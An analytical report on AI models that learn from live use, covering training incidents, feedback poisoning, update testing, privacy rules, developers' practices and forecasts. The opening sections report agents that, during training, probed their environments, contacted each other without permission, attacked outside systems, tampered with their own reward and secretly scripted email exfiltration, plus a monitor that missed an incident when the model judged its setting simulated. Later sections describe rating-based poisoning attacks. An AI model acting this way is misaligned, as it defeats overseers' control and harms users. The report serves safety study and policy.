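The agents in these incidents were in training or under test, often without the safeguards of a released product, and none was learning from customers in deployment. The incidents still matter because RL can strengthen the behaviour behind them. OpenAI studied a training run that contributed to the model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack. During the run, agents probed their surroundings and contacted each other without permission increasingly often, and training reinforced the probing.

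Anthropic tested the connection directly by training a model on 80 real RL environments in which cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, the trained model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward, and it behaved much worse than it had before this training. Anthropic picked the environments for their faults, so the experiment doesn't measure how much harm a typical training run does. But live rewards have faults too, as Cursor found with Composer, and a developer can't inspect every live situation before the model learns from it.

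The companies' remedies also make live learning harder. OpenAI resumed training only after barring internet access, and an agent can't learn from the live world without some connection to it.

The best approach so far is to run the agent under a product's ordinary safeguards and train it only on what it does there. Composer's live training uses sessions that would have happened anyway, so nobody has to run risky experiments with the model, and a programmer can undo most edits. When an agent can send money or delete records, the developer needs a second system that checks each action before it takes effect. Anthropic now runs such a monitor in its risky evaluations and RL environments, and built the RL version to avoid encouraging the model to evade it. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

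These monitors are not fully reliable. In tests, Anthropic's new blocking monitors caught the kinds of behaviour seen in its incidents. But another monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the worst incident because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

### Users who teach the model bad behaviour

Some users will try to corrupt a system that learns from live use. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that adapted to its conversations. Users soon got it to post racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Some of the worst posts just repeated what users had told Tay to say, so the episode is evidence of poor filtering as well as bad learning.

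Meta was better prepared in August 2022, when it released BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that collected feedback for later training. Its researchers had worked on ways to tell helpful users from trolls. The bot still made offensive remarks within days, but these came mostly from its existing training and what it found on the web.

A subtler attacker would choose a topic that few other users ask about. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who, like ordinary users, could only write prompts and rate the answers. They trained an open model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the attacker. The model endorsed a false claim about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and in up to 65% afterwards. In a separate attack, the model learned to write code with a particular security flaw in 60% of open-ended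 tasks. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the attack.

The number of bad ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 bad ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% before training. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the bad ratings all push the model in the same direction, while honest ratings on other subjects do little to counteract them. If so, a million honest ratings of recipes and essays would hardly help correct a false claim about an obscure company.

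The attack had clear limits. When the researchers asked open-ended questions about the invented animal or the financial news, the model usually gave its normal answer. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were bad, it gave the attacker's answer only 16% of the time. A second training method also produced much weaker effects, with 11% in multiple choice. It seems easier to make a model prefer a bad habit it already has than to teach it a new falsehood. This is a risk for coding assistants, because any model that has seen a lot of code has seen insecure code. The experiments did not test data on Cursor's scale, where 100 bad reactions might be one in a million. But using a stronger model does not in itself prevent the attack. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes research in which larger models often generalised the poisoned behaviour more strongly.

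A provider can limit how many ratings count from each account, look for groups of accounts that push the same unusual answer, and refuse to learn facts from ratings. An attacker can get around the first limit by opening more accounts, unless accounts cost money. Mathematical guarantees are still at an early stage. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) tries to certify how well online learning withstands an attacker who adapts as the model changes, but its test on human feedback used a reward model that only computes a weighted sum of a text's features. An individual agent at level 5 is harder for strangers to reach, but its owner has fewer honest reactions to help expose a dishonest colleague.

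### Testing a model that keeps changing

A safety test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested, and an update can make it obsolete even if everyone who supplied the data meant well. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) trained two small language models on harmless data, including school mathematics and code, and found that attempts to make them misbehave succeeded more often afterwards, which it treats as a case of catastrophic forgetting. Training for safety can also have side effects. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an outsider, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* quotes OpenAI as saying that the behaviour might come from training the model to resist hidden instructions in what it reads, but that the company was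 uncertain.

An update can also disable safeguards outside the model. Some safety filters read a model's internal representations, and *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) points out that their developers typically assume those representations stay stable from one version to the next. OpenAI's new monitoring starts with detectors of this kind. A provider that updates its model several times a day would have to check the detectors as often as it checks the model.

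Developers can reduce the risk with four techniques. The most familiar is regression testing, in which they run every new version on the same tasks and check for lower scores. Cursor does this before each release of Composer. Regression tests catch known faults, but Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal behaviour as serious as that in its incidents. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. For robots, *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) considers exhaustive regression testing impractical, because robots can encounter too many situations and don't always respond to the same one in the same way.

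In a staged release, the provider first gives the new version to a small share of users. Suppose a fault affects a fraction $f$ of sessions. The chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ sessions is

$$P=1-(1-f)^n$$

If a fault affects a fraction $f$ of sessions, the provider needs about $3/f$ sessions for a 95% chance that it occurs at least once. If the fault affects one session in 100,000, that means 300,000 sessions, which a popular service may handle in an hour. However, someone still has to recognise the fault, and about three users will already have suffered from it. A short trial also can't show what an agent does on the second day of a long task.

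If something goes wrong, the provider can roll back to an earlier checkpoint. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it discarded three days of RL on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking. At Composer's fastest pace, rolling back three days would undo about 14 updates, including any good changes users had received. A rollback also can't undo what the agent has already done, such as sending an email.

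The fourth technique limits how far the model may move from a version that has passed a full set of tests. In symbols:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{new}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{tested}}\right)\le\varepsilon$$

The left side is the KL divergence between the two versions' token probabilities, averaged over typical requests, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit. The provider has to compare the model with the tested version, not the previous one, because many small updates could otherwise add up to a change of any size. Once the model reaches the limit, it can't learn much more until the provider thoroughly tests a new version and measures from there. But the average can hide a dangerous change, because it will hardly rise if the model behaves differently in only one conversation in a million.

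Only part of Cursor's five-hour cycle is available for testing, which is enough for automated regression tests, a brief trial with a few users, and some automatic monitoring. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and its staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work. Longer tests don't fit in the cycle. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours, so a full-length reproduction of one would finish after the next version was already in use. METR's independent investigation of those incidents has an initial term of eight weeks, during which Cursor could release nearly 270 versions of Composer.

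A provider could run two schedules, with quick checks on every update and a full monthly audit that resets the limit on how much the model may change. Quick checks would be enough for a minor change, such as learning to write fewer comments, but an update that gave the agent new abilities should wait for the audit. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that continual learning could undermine rules that treat a model as a fixed object, and suggests monitoring after release as a partial remedy. How well monitoring works will depend on how quickly it finds a fault and how much harm the agent can do in the meantime.

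### Whose work a model may learn from

Providers treat individuals and businesses very differently. These are the main rules in the terms and privacy pages that four of them published in 2025, and providers revise such rules often:

| Provider | Individual accounts | Business customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may train on conversations unless the user opts out | It does not train on their data by default |
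| Anthropic | It trains on chats and coding sessions if the user's settings allow it, and may then keep the data for up to five years | It does not train on their data unless they agree |
| Google | It may use Gemini chats to improve its models while the user's activity setting is on | It does not train general models on Workspace data without permission |
| Cursor | It may train on code and editor activity unless the user turns on Privacy Mode | An administrator can enforce Privacy Mode for everyone |

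Rating an answer can override a user's choice to opt out of training. OpenAI's help pages said that if someone who had opted out still rated an answer, the company might train on the whole conversation. A person who clicks thumbs-down to report a fault may not realize she is also supplying a training example. Implicit feedback is even harder to notice.

These defaults give providers much more access to private chats and hobby projects than to work inside companies, but the case for learning on the job rests mainly on that work. Patel's hive mind would need thousands of firms to give up a protection they now get automatically, and to accept that competitors might benefit. A provider could offer a discount in return, or train a separate adapter for each firm and promise to keep the firm's lessons in it. The adapter is easier to justify to a cautious client, but it gives up the benefit of pooling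 lessons across firms.

The customer's permission may not be enough. A law firm can agree to let an agent learn from its files, but the files also contain information about clients, opponents and witnesses who were never asked. The firm may owe its clients confidentiality regardless of what the software contract allows.

Permission is also hard to withdraw. A provider can delete a conversation stored as a note, but once the conversation has influenced the weights, deleting the log does not remove its effect. The most dependable remedy is to return to a checkpoint from before the conversation and repeat all later updates without it. If the model is updated every five hours, removing a conversation after a week would mean repeating about 34 updates, and on-policy methods would need fresh data for each one. European data-protection law gives people a right to erasure in some circumstances, so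 providers could be legally required to remove a conversation's influence. Deletion is much simpler when each customer has a separate adapter, since the provider can delete the whole adapter.

### Approving changes in advance

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not forbid systems from learning after release, and its definition of AI mentions systems that adapt after deployment. The strictest relevant rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or decide who gets credit. The provider of a high-risk system must show that it meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market, and again after a "substantial modification".

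This would be unworkable for a system that keeps learning if every update counted, so the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the documentation for the original assessment. An unplanned change can still trigger a new assessment. Providers must also protect high-risk systems against data poisoning and against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence what the system learns from later. Suppose a hiring system underrates graduates of one college, so recruiters never interview them. If the system learns only from the people they hire, it will get no data that could correct its error.

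Most coding assistants fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category, although the developers of the general-purpose models behind them have separate duties. The language tutor Silver and Sutton describe could count as high-risk, because the Act's list includes systems that evaluate what students have learned.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for medical software. Congress confirmed its power to approve changes in advance in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI software in December 2024. Together with its Canadian and British counterparts, it had also issued guiding principles in 2023, which *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025), a paper on changing AI models safely, cites. A manufacturer may submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the product. The plan has three parts:

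1. A description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for making them, including what data it will use, how it will retrain and test the software, and what result each new version must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. For example, the plan for a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners. The new version would have to find at least 95% of strokes in a test set kept out of training, and raise no more false alarms than the old version. If it failed, hospitals would keep the old version. The manufacturer would have to apply again if it wanted the program to look for tumours as well.

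The guidance allows plans for both automatic and manual updates, whether they are the same for everyone or differ between hospitals. So the procedure could in principle cover both a shared model at level 4 and a local one at level 5. It would suit a product like Cursor's Tab, which has one task and a result the company can measure. A provider could specify in advance that updates may change how often Tab makes suggestions, but not how often it suggests insecure code.

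An agent that does an employee's whole job is much harder to fit into such a plan. Its provider can't list every useful thing it might learn, and no fixed test set covers all of its work. The provider could still specify in advance what must never change, such as which systems the agent may enter and which actions need a person's approval, and enforce those limits in software that training cannot alter. Much of what the agent learns within those limits would still be untested.

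## What AI developers had done by late 2026

A regulator can approve a model's changes in advance only if the developer explains how the model learns, and developers of language models disclose little about this. Their disclosures for 2024 to 2026 mostly concern stored memories (level 1) and retraining on logged use (level 2). Cursor has gone further by building simulations from real sessions (level 3) and updating a shared model from live feedback (level 4). Level 5, where an individual agent's weights change as it works, is still a research design or a company's plan in every case described below.

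### Memory and retraining at the large developers

According to Transformer, Claude remembers users by storing information from chats in a separate database and looking it up when needed, much as it would open an attached file. ChatGPT also has a memory, which OpenAI listed among the changes behind the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. Neither memory changes the model's weights, so both are level 1.

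The GPT-4o update is also good evidence of level 2. OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, trained the model on ratings it had already collected, and released the result as a new version. It withdrew that version within days, but the withdrawal is not evidence of how OpenAI has used ratings since.

For Anthropic and Google, the evidence for level 2 comes from their terms for individual users. Anthropic states that it trains on users' data if their settings allow it, while Google states only that it may train on users' data. These terms don't specify how much of this data goes into a particular model, or whether the company imitates the conversations, fits a reward model to them or turns them into simulated tasks, which would be level 3.

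Google also lets business customers adapt Gemini on Vertex AI, its platform for building AI applications, by training a small adapter on top of the frozen model. The result resembles level 5 because each customer gets its own weights, but the adapter changes only when someone prepares data and starts a training run. An insurer that retrained its adapter every quarter would be at level 2, but for a single customer.

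Google's research is ahead of its products. Titans, a design from December 2024, attaches a small memory network to a frozen main model. The memory network changes its own weights when it receives surprising input, so an unusual house rule should change them more than a routine request would. This is close to the mechanism that level 5 requires.

Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, was less impressed by Nested Learning, Google's later design with fast and slow layers. He told the publication Transformer that it probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less", and that people still have to supply such systems with neatly packaged data. Google tested how well the model retained information, but not whether it could learn new skills in real-world settings.

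Meta has described its use of live data in much more detail. Nie and colleagues trained models for its AI characters using conversations with the public. Meta released each model separately, so this is level 2, even though the cycle repeats. The experiments with hearts as a reward were also level 2, since Meta trained those models before showing them to users.

In China, Tencent reached level 2 by retraining its code-completion model on the code that programmers kept and serving the retrained model to its customers. JD.com trained a shopping agent on customer logs but tested it only on other logs, so its paper describes an experiment rather than a working service. ByteDance's large token counts measure how much people use its models, but they are not evidence that the models learn from this use.

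Developers that publish their weights, such as Moonshot, which makes Kimi, can't collect data on how people use downloaded copies. The company that runs a copy can collect that data, as Cursor can with Composer 2, which it built from one of Moonshot's models.

### Cursor's return to simulation

Cursor is the clearest case of level 4. In first-hand accounts, Jain explains how users' reactions change Tab's weights, and Jackson and colleagues explain the same for Composer 1.5. Both accounts include results from real users. Each checkpoint still has fixed weights while people use it, but Cursor can replace it within hours.

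Cursor emphasised simulated training for its next models. When it released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, it attributed the model's improvements to larger-scale training, more complex RL environments and new learning methods, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Cursor trained it on 25 times more synthetic data than Composer 2, in the form of difficult coding tasks, and warned that this had made the model more prone to reward hacking.

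One of the new methods is a form of self-distillation. In Cursor's example, the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, deep into a long attempt. The training system inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point, then trains the model to match the probabilities it produces with the reminder in its context. The reward for the whole attempt still applies. OpenClaw-RL combines scores and hints in much the same way, but it takes its hints from reactions to the agent's work in use. Cursor's training system can write this hint itself because it has the list of available tools, so a developer can apply the methods of live learning without using data from deployment.

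Outsiders can't tell how much Composer 2.5 learned from users. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI website, lists the data for the model's additional pretraining and fine-tuning as undisclosed. The measured gains from live training are for Composer 1.5. Cursor may have kept its five-hour cycle running on later versions, but no one outside the company can judge whether the benefit lasted unless it publishes similar results for them.

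### What Grok gained from SpaceX's purchase of Cursor

The rocket company SpaceX completed its $60 billion acquisition of Cursor on 14 August 2026, according to Business Standard's *Elon Musk's SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of AI startup Cursor*. SpaceX also owns Elon Musk's AI business, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). SpaceX and Cursor had been working together on model training since April (Cursor, 2026).

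Cursor's data reached Grok, SpaceXAI's model family, before the purchase was final. In July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI said it had trained Grok 4.5 alongside Cursor. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* adds that training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, which show how developers work with agents and how agents use code and software tools. This is first-hand evidence of level 2. The data probably doesn't represent all customers equally, because people who turn on Privacy Mode keep their code out of training.

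There is much less reason to think that Grok learns through Cursor's live loop. Cursor's announcement does not mention real-time RL, and Grok 4.5's RL took place in constructed environments. Engineers specified a problem and how to verify a solution, and large groups of agents then built, tested and refined the environment. Cursor says some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. It doesn't say that the problems came from users' sessions, so this work doesn't clearly count even as level 3.

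Later versions of Grok improved through similar work. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes a longer stage of additional training, partly on model-generated data. SpaceXAI then used Grok 4.5 to rewrite the fine-tuning examples and filtered out faulty ones before starting RL. *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) attributes the improvement to a new, larger base model and a longer RL run, weighted towards problems that take many hours. It doesn't mention live feedback either. SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.7 to work with the software behind Grok Bot, a product in which a team of agents handles assignments throughout the day, but it could have done this with a copy of that software rather than the live product.

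SpaceXAI now has what it would need for a live loop. It renamed Cursor's editor Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). But it still lets users choose other companies' models, including Anthropic's and Google's. A session with Claude could provide a realistic task for a simulation, but not on-policy data for Grok, because the user is reacting to edits that Claude wrote. A live loop would have to rely on the sessions in which people chose Grok.

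Test results don't show how much Cursor's data has helped Grok. Cursor left its own test, CursorBench, out of Grok 4.5's published results because an earlier copy of Cursor's codebase had accidentally got into the training data. Cursor said it had removed the codebase from the training data for future models. On CursorBench 4.0, SpaceXAI reports 46.3% for Grok 4.7, 41.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51.8% for Claude Fable 5.1. Grok therefore trails Fable even though SpaceXAI owns the editor. But Fable costs five times as much per input token, and the models differ in many other ways, so Grok might have done considerably worse without Cursor's data.

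### The record by developer

The table is not based on a systematic search of system cards and product announcements. It leaves out Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, and most Chinese developers, and it may omit some practices of the companies it includes. So a missing level is not evidence that a company does nothing at that level.

| Developer | Practice | Date | Level | Who says so |
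|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT has a memory of its users | April 2025 | 1 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Users' ratings served as one of GPT-4o's rewards | April 2025 | 2 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Claude looks up stored information from earlier chats | January 2026 | 1 | Transformer |
| Anthropic | It trains on individuals' chats and coding sessions if their settings allow it | 2025 | 2 | Anthropic's terms |
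| Google | It may train on Gemini chats while the user's activity setting is on | 2025 | 2, as a permission | Google's terms |
| Google | Business customers can train adapters for Gemini | January 2026 | 2, for one customer | Transformer |
| Meta | It trained successive character models on live conversations | Reported in 2026 | 2 | Nie and colleagues |
| SpaceXAI | It trained Grok 4.5 on Cursor's usage data | July 2026 | 2 | Cursor |
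| Tencent | It retrained a code-completion model on the code users kept | Reported in 2026 | 2 | Dong, Liang and colleagues |
| JD.com | It trained a shopping agent on customer logs | Reported in 2026 | 2, as an experiment | Zhang and colleagues |
| Cursor | It trained Composer 2 in simulations of real sessions | 2026 | 3 | Cursor's technical report |
| Cursor | It updated Tab from accepted and rejected suggestions | 2025 | 4 | Jain |
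| Cursor | It updated Composer 1.5 as often as every five hours | March 2026 | 4 | Jackson and colleagues |

### Frequent releases and old knowledge

AI developers now release new models so often that users could easily believe the models are learning from use. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July, Grok 4.6 on 12 August and Grok 4.7 on 21 September, 35 and 40 days apart. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

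These intervals are still far longer than Cursor's five hours. SpaceXAI's explanation of Grok 4.6 also shows that a developer can use additional training, rewritten examples and RL to release a new version five weeks after the last one.

Announcements of improvements don't show whether developers trained on live feedback either. LatestLY describes Grok 4.20 Beta 2 as better at following instructions and less likely to hallucinate, but ordinary fine-tuning could also have produced both improvements. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced GPT-6.2 Sol and Astra in November, he said there was more work to do on making the models nice to work with and that OpenAI would prioritise this in upcoming releases. He implied that the company fixes complaints through releases. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes him and reports that feedback on Astra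 was mostly negative.

Outsiders can also roughly estimate when a model's pretraining data ends by giving it multiple-choice questions about what happened on particular days. With eight possible answers, a model that knows nothing about a day should be right about one time in eight, so they look for the period when its accuracy falls to that level.

Tests of this kind in 2026 suggest that several Claude releases, from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5, share a pretrained base with knowledge up to about the end of 2025. Opus 5 seemed to have no more knowledge of later events than the earlier models, although its published cutoff was May 2026. If these releases do share a base, Anthropic produced them by repeating the later stages of training on that base. GPT-5.6, by contrast, seemed to have a different base from GPT-5.5.

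This is evidence that the Claude releases had not continuously absorbed the news from users' conversations. But it doesn't rule out live RL, because users' ratings contain almost no information about current events. Composer could be updated every five hours and learn to write fewer comments without learning who won last month's election. Knowledge of recent events would not prove live learning either, since a developer can add recent articles to the training data.

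Testers have also found that newer models, when pressed to identify themselves, often give the name of an older model. This fits level 2, because logs of old conversations contain the older model's name. The name could also come from web pages where people have posted such conversations.

### Models that people use while training continues

Lambert expected developers to release intermediate checkpoints of long training runs. Musk has nearly confirmed this for Grok. Before Grok 4.5's public release, he announced that it had entered private testing at SpaceX and Tesla while RL was steadily improving it, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*.

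In November, Elon Musk said that the next model, Grok 4.8, had finished pretraining and was "in RL", and that some Grok Bot users would get it later that week, according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*. On 29 November, *xAI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the technology consultancy Big Hat Group, still described the model as reportedly in beta testing, with no release date.

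These statements are good evidence that SpaceXAI lets people use a model before its training is finished, or at least plans to, but not that the model learns from those people. A company might watch for crashes and complaints during testing while continuing the RL run on simulated tasks. It would reach level 4 only if testers' reactions helped determine the next weight update. Claims that another developer's users are talking to a checkpoint from an unfinished RL run should count as unconfirmed until that developer says so.

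### Start-ups that sell or plan continual learning

Some start-ups, including Malde's company Trajectory, sell tools for learning from live use. In January, Datawizz (2026) announced Continuous Learning, a product for companies with specialised models. In a customer-support system, an employee's edits to a suggested reply become preference data, and a reopened ticket counts as a bad outcome. The product tests each update against the requests the company actually receives before releasing it.

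Datawizz's product is mostly a more convenient form of level 2, despite its name. The company says "continuous" is a setting and that the product is not always on. Its founder, Iddo Gino, says the aim is to make retraining easier and base it on evidence, not to do it more often. The announcement describes how the product works but gives no measurements of how much a customer's model improved.

Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence have much more ambitious plans. Oak Lab wants to build individual agents that never stop learning, while Ineffable plans to start with agents in simulations. So far, their work shows more about what investors and researchers hope for than about what customers can use.

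### What disclosure would settle

A developer's silence is weak evidence that it isn't learning from live use. Suppose one developer in three updates its models from live feedback, and half of those would say so publicly. A developer that says nothing would still have a 20% chance of learning from live feedback. If only one in ten would say so, the chance would be 31%, slightly below the initial 33%.

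The documents that accompany AI models often don't show whether recent conversations with users have changed a model's weights. handyai's *Model Drop*, a newsletter article, notes that Grok 4.5 had no model card and no published knowledge cutoff at launch. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes that model's card as covering capability benchmarks and safeguard evaluations. A card could cover both thoroughly and still omit this information.

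A developer could remove most of the uncertainty by publishing:

- which user data changes the weights, and whether the model imitates it, receives rewards based on it or practises in simulations built from it;
- how much time usually passes between a session and the update that uses it;
- whether the data comes from the same checkpoint that the update changes;
- a dated record of every change to the weights that users receive;
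- a comparison with a version trained in the same way but without the live data.

Most of these would help identify the level, and the comparison would show whether the live data had helped. None requires a company to publish private conversations or the details of its algorithms. A company might still object that competitors could learn which kinds of feedback work.

Outsiders can check only part of this. Suppose someone sends a model the same question 1,000 times a day, and it answers "yes" 600 times on Monday and 700 times on Tuesday. Chance would typically change the count by about 20, so something about the service has almost certainly changed. It could be the weights, the standing instructions or the software that runs the model. Even if the developer confirmed that it had changed the weights, the test couldn't show whether users' reactions were the reason.

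## How soon it may arrive

Outsiders often can't tell whether users' reactions have changed a model's weights, so forecasts about live learning are hard to check. Most forecasters have made this harder by not defining what would count as its arrival.

### What the forecasters predicted

In April 2025, Silver and Sutton called the transition to the era of experience "imminent" and said it might already have started, but they gave no date. They describe an era in which experience is the main way AI improves, so a single product that learns from its users would not mark its arrival.

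Sholto Douglas of Anthropic gave 2026 as the date for a "satisfying" solution to continual learning but did not define one. Transformer also quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who thought the field was "three or four or five" big papers away from a solution, an estimate that can't be converted into a year. Bing Liu's standard is easier to apply. He told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was facing, and absorb what it learned without overwriting old memories.

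In a June 2025 essay, Dwarkesh Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning. He thought it would be real progress, but that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. Six months later, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* described how models might improve mainly through use by the end of 2027. This schedule is more optimistic than the December one, but both could be right, because a provider with millions of users can learn a lot from them with methods far less efficient than a person's. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026) lists Patel among those who updated their timelines again in November, so he may no longer hold the December estimate.

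The AI 2027 scenario, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, is more specific. From January 2027, its fictional leading company updates the weights of its best model every day. The previous day's version generates the new training data, largely by doing practice tasks, and the company at first uses the model only for its own research. This part of the scenario could therefore come true without any learning from customers. In a comment under Patel's December essay, Kokotajlo wrote that the scenario's more human-like form of continual learning comes later in 2027, after AI has sped up research. At the time, he expected the real process to take longer.

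| Forecast | Made | Due | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience becomes the main source of improvement (Silver and Sutton) | April 2025 | "Imminent" | Not yet for live use, arguable if simulations count |
| Continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" (Douglas) | By January 2026 | End of 2026 | No public sign at level 5, too vague to judge otherwise |
| AI companies release something they call continual learning (Patel) | December 2025 | End of 2026 | Partly right |
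| A leading model's weights change daily (AI 2027) | April 2025 | January 2027 | Not due |
| Models improve mainly through use (Patel) | June 2026 | End of 2027 | Not due |
| Human-level continual learning (Patel) | December 2025 | About 2030 to 2035 | Not due |

### How the early forecasts have done

Silver and Sutton's prediction of an "imminent" transition was about right for the first commercial examples of level 4, since Cursor's live training of Tab and Composer became public within a year of their essay. But Cursor still relied mainly on simulations, and no known product has reached level 5. The transition is much further along if experience includes simulated practice, as the essay's definition allows. Developers don't publish enough about their training to show whether such practice is now the main source of improvement.

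Whether Douglas's prediction came true depends on which level counts. Memory and periodic retraining, levels 1 and 2, existed before he made it, so counting them would make the prediction trivial. Simulations built from logs don't let a model learn from its own work as it happens. Cursor's level 4 updates are a modest advance. Nothing public meets Liu's standard. With weeks of 2026 left, the prediction has failed under any demanding interpretation, unless Anthropic has a solution it hasn't disclosed.

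Patel's more modest prediction for 2026 was more accurate. Datawizz's Continuous Learning matches it in name, but Datawizz is a start-up, not one of the large developers he was discussing. Cursor's real-time RL matches it more closely in substance than in name.

A useful forecasting question needs a rule that two people would apply the same way. One example is whether, by the end of 2027, the developer of a general-purpose assistant will publish evidence that feedback from live sessions changes the model's weights at least once a week, along with a comparison with the same model trained without that feedback. The answer would settle whether level 4 had spread beyond coding, but not whether level 5 had arrived.

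Level 5 could also reach large firms years before individuals. In August 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* estimated that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when it generates more than 2,400 responses at once. A large company's staff and agents could keep a private copy that busy, but a single user might need over 100 times as much computing power per response. Adapters would avoid most of this extra computation, so the estimate matters only if an agent has to change all its weights to learn.

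### How many rounds of learning fit into five years

Once live learning works, its speed will depend partly on how long actions take to produce results. Silver and Sutton expect the wait for drug trials and other slow experiments to act as a "natural brake."

If a system must see the results of one round before it begins the next, the number of rounds is

$$N=\frac{H}{d+u}$$

where $H$ is the total time available, $d$ is the wait for feedback, and $u$ is the time needed to gather enough of it, update the model and release the new version. Programmers usually react to an edit within an hour, and Cursor's whole cycle takes about five hours. Five years contain about 43,800 hours, enough for 8,760 rounds. If the feedback is whether a business succeeded after a year, there is time for only five.

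Suppose the aim is to halve the model's errors, and every round removes the same share $s$ of those that remain. Then $(1-s)^N=0.5$, which gives these results:

| Feedback | Rounds in five years | Share of errors each round must remove |
|---|---|---|
| A programmer's reaction, in a five-hour cycle | 8,760 | 0.008% |
| Sales after one month | 60 | 1.1% |
| A business outcome after one year | 5 | 13% |
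| The result of a three-year drug trial | 1 | 50% |

Running more copies doesn't shorten the wait, because the results would still arrive a year after the advice. But a million agents could each advise a different company and pool their million results, so the developer would learn more from each round and might well achieve the 13%.

Staggering the work doesn't remove the delay either. If the developer starts a new group of companies every day, results will arrive daily from the second year onwards, allowing about 1,460 updates in the remaining four years. But each update will be based on decisions that a year-old version of the model made. The model can improve steadily, but any idea that depends on an earlier result will still have to wait a year for it.

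Developers can speed up training by using an early sign of the final result. If first-month sales predict which companies will survive, the model gets 60 rounds instead of five. But it may learn to raise first-month sales at the expense of everything later, for example through discounts the company can't afford. The developer would have to keep checking the early sign against the final outcome, and each check takes a year. Simulation is faster still, but a simulated market is only as accurate as its builders' knowledge of real customers.

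Slow feedback limits AI research much less. Someone who changes a training method can often test it on a small model within days, without waiting for a patient or a market to respond. Learning from deployment could therefore be slow to produce better drugs or companies even as AI systems quickly get better at programming and at designing other AI systems.

### Whether the leader would pull away

In jobs with quick feedback, a model could improve very fast by combining lessons from many sessions. In August, the Dwarkesh Podcast predicted daily updates based on millions of sessions and a growing advantage for whoever is ahead. The best model would attract the most difficult and useful work, receive the best feedback and improve further. Companies would also feel pressure to release models earlier. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but released it publicly only in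 June. If models learned mainly from use, a competitor could spend those four months catching up.

Patel's December essay gives reasons to doubt that one company will gain a runaway lead. Companies had previously expected user engagement and synthetic data to produce a self-reinforcing advantage, yet competition grew fiercer. He also suggested that the benefits of deployment might follow a power law in the number of agents at work. If each tenfold increase in agents reduced errors by 20%, a company with twice as many agents as its rival would make only about 6.5% fewer errors. That might win customers, but it would be unlikely to stop rivals from catching up, especially if they soon copied the company's method.

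These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real rate for agents in ordinary jobs. The advantage would be larger if better models kept receiving new kinds of work, because each new kind would start near the steep part of the curve.

### What this means for forecasts of transformative AI

The shortest forecasts in late 2026 depend on AI speeding up AI research, not on learning from customers. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an 11-week investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR examined internal data, interviewed staff and published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been gaining about 29 points a year on a combined index of tests, up from about 15. The new rate was 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about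 how hard the test questions were gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

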